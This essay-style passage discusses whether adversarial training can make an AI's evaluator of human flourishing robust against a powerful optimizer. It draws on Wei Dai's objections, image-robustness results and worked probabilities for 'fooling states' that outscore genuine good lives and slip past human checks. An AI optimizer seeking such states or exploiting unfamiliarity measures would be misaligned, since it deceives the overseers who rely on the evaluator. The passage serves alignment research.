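Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, doubts that adversarial training can be carried over to human values. For an evaluator of flourishing, the objective would become

min over *θ* of *E*[ max over *s′* in *A*(*s*) of *L*(*V*_θ(*o*(*s′*)), *y*) ]

where *A*(*s*) is, as before, the set of states an optimizer can reach from *s* without altering whether the people in it live well, and *y* records whether they do. Dai's objection is that we know neither *A*(*s*) nor *y*. If the optimizer is a superintelligence rearranging the universe, its permitted changes may include almost anything. And researchers who work with images copy the label from the original photograph to every nearby one, which makes no sense for states that differ greatly from any that people have judged.

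The malware and patch results partly answer the first half of this. A defender can use a set larger than *A*(*s*), and rough descriptions have protected against attacks the defender never saw. But too large a set makes the evaluator inaccurate. When Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand changes of up to 32 out of 255 in every pixel, it misread more than 90% of ordinary stop signs. An evaluator that had to withstand every change a superintelligence could make might be unable to tell good lives from bad ones. The patch approach is more promising against an optimizer with known and limited means, such as a program that sets the rules of one housing scheme.

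A reader who disagreed with Dai pointed out that very large image models have come to rely on shape much more than on fine texture, as people do. When shape and texture conflicted, one such model went by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai suspected that researchers had achieved this partly by working towards the benchmark that measures it. He added that the change had taken a decade or more, which would be too late if the first very powerful AIs learned the wrong values.

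Dai considered getting the labels by asking people directly how good each new state is, but he thought this would be slow, and risky if people's own judgements can be fooled. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 500 million images, most of them computer-generated, and needed no new labels for the altered versions because they assumed that the label never changes. If one person spent a minute labelling a single altered version of each image, the work would take about 950 years without a break, and judging a life takes much longer than a minute.

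People could check only the states the judge scores highest. One robot arm needed no more than 75 of these checks for each task, but they were easy to make because anyone could see whether the mug was on the coaster. The Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of finding and correcting its mistakes.

Errors that the labellers share with the evaluator would also survive any amount of checking. Suppose that one candidate state in a million is a fooling state that outscores everything else, that people recognize 99% of such states, and that retraining removes every kind they recognize. One candidate in 100 million would still be a fooling state, and people would approve all of those that remained. A search through ten million candidates would choose a fooling state 9.5% of the time, down from almost always, and a search through 100 million would do so 63% of the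 time.

Better evidence would help more than extra time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues note that even with extra time, people may not work out what an altered image originally showed. Another reader argued that human perception isn't built to handle wholly new situations either, and that people cope by experimenting, reflecting and telling each other what they find. On this view, people should base a label for an unfamiliar life on visits, private conversations away from the scene and a second look some years later. Such labels would be more trustworthy but much scarcer. Dai wanted to go further, by first working out how people should settle philosophical questions and then using the answer to correct both their values and the evaluator's. A third reader doubted that this is possible, because any such inquiry has to start from concepts it has not justified.

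A conservative objective model lowers the score of unfamiliar states. This requires no new labels and no list of permitted changes, but it also penalizes real improvements. If a familiar good life scores 1.0, a fooling state 1.1 and an unprecedented, better life 1.2, a penalty of 0.3 on everything unfamiliar leaves the familiar life on top. The penalty doesn't correct wrong scores for familiar lives, such as the comfortable, lonely ones. It also requires a measure of unfamiliarity, which an optimizer can exploit too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention systems that detect unusual images very reliably in ordinary tests but fail against inputs designed to pass as usual.

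Designers could combine the penalty with fresh labels by keeping the evaluator's score for a new kind of life low until people had examined several examples for long enough. The optimizer could then introduce new ways of living only as fast as people could check them. The operators would be tempted to shorten the checks for plans that looked especially good, which would include any plan that fooled both them and the evaluator.
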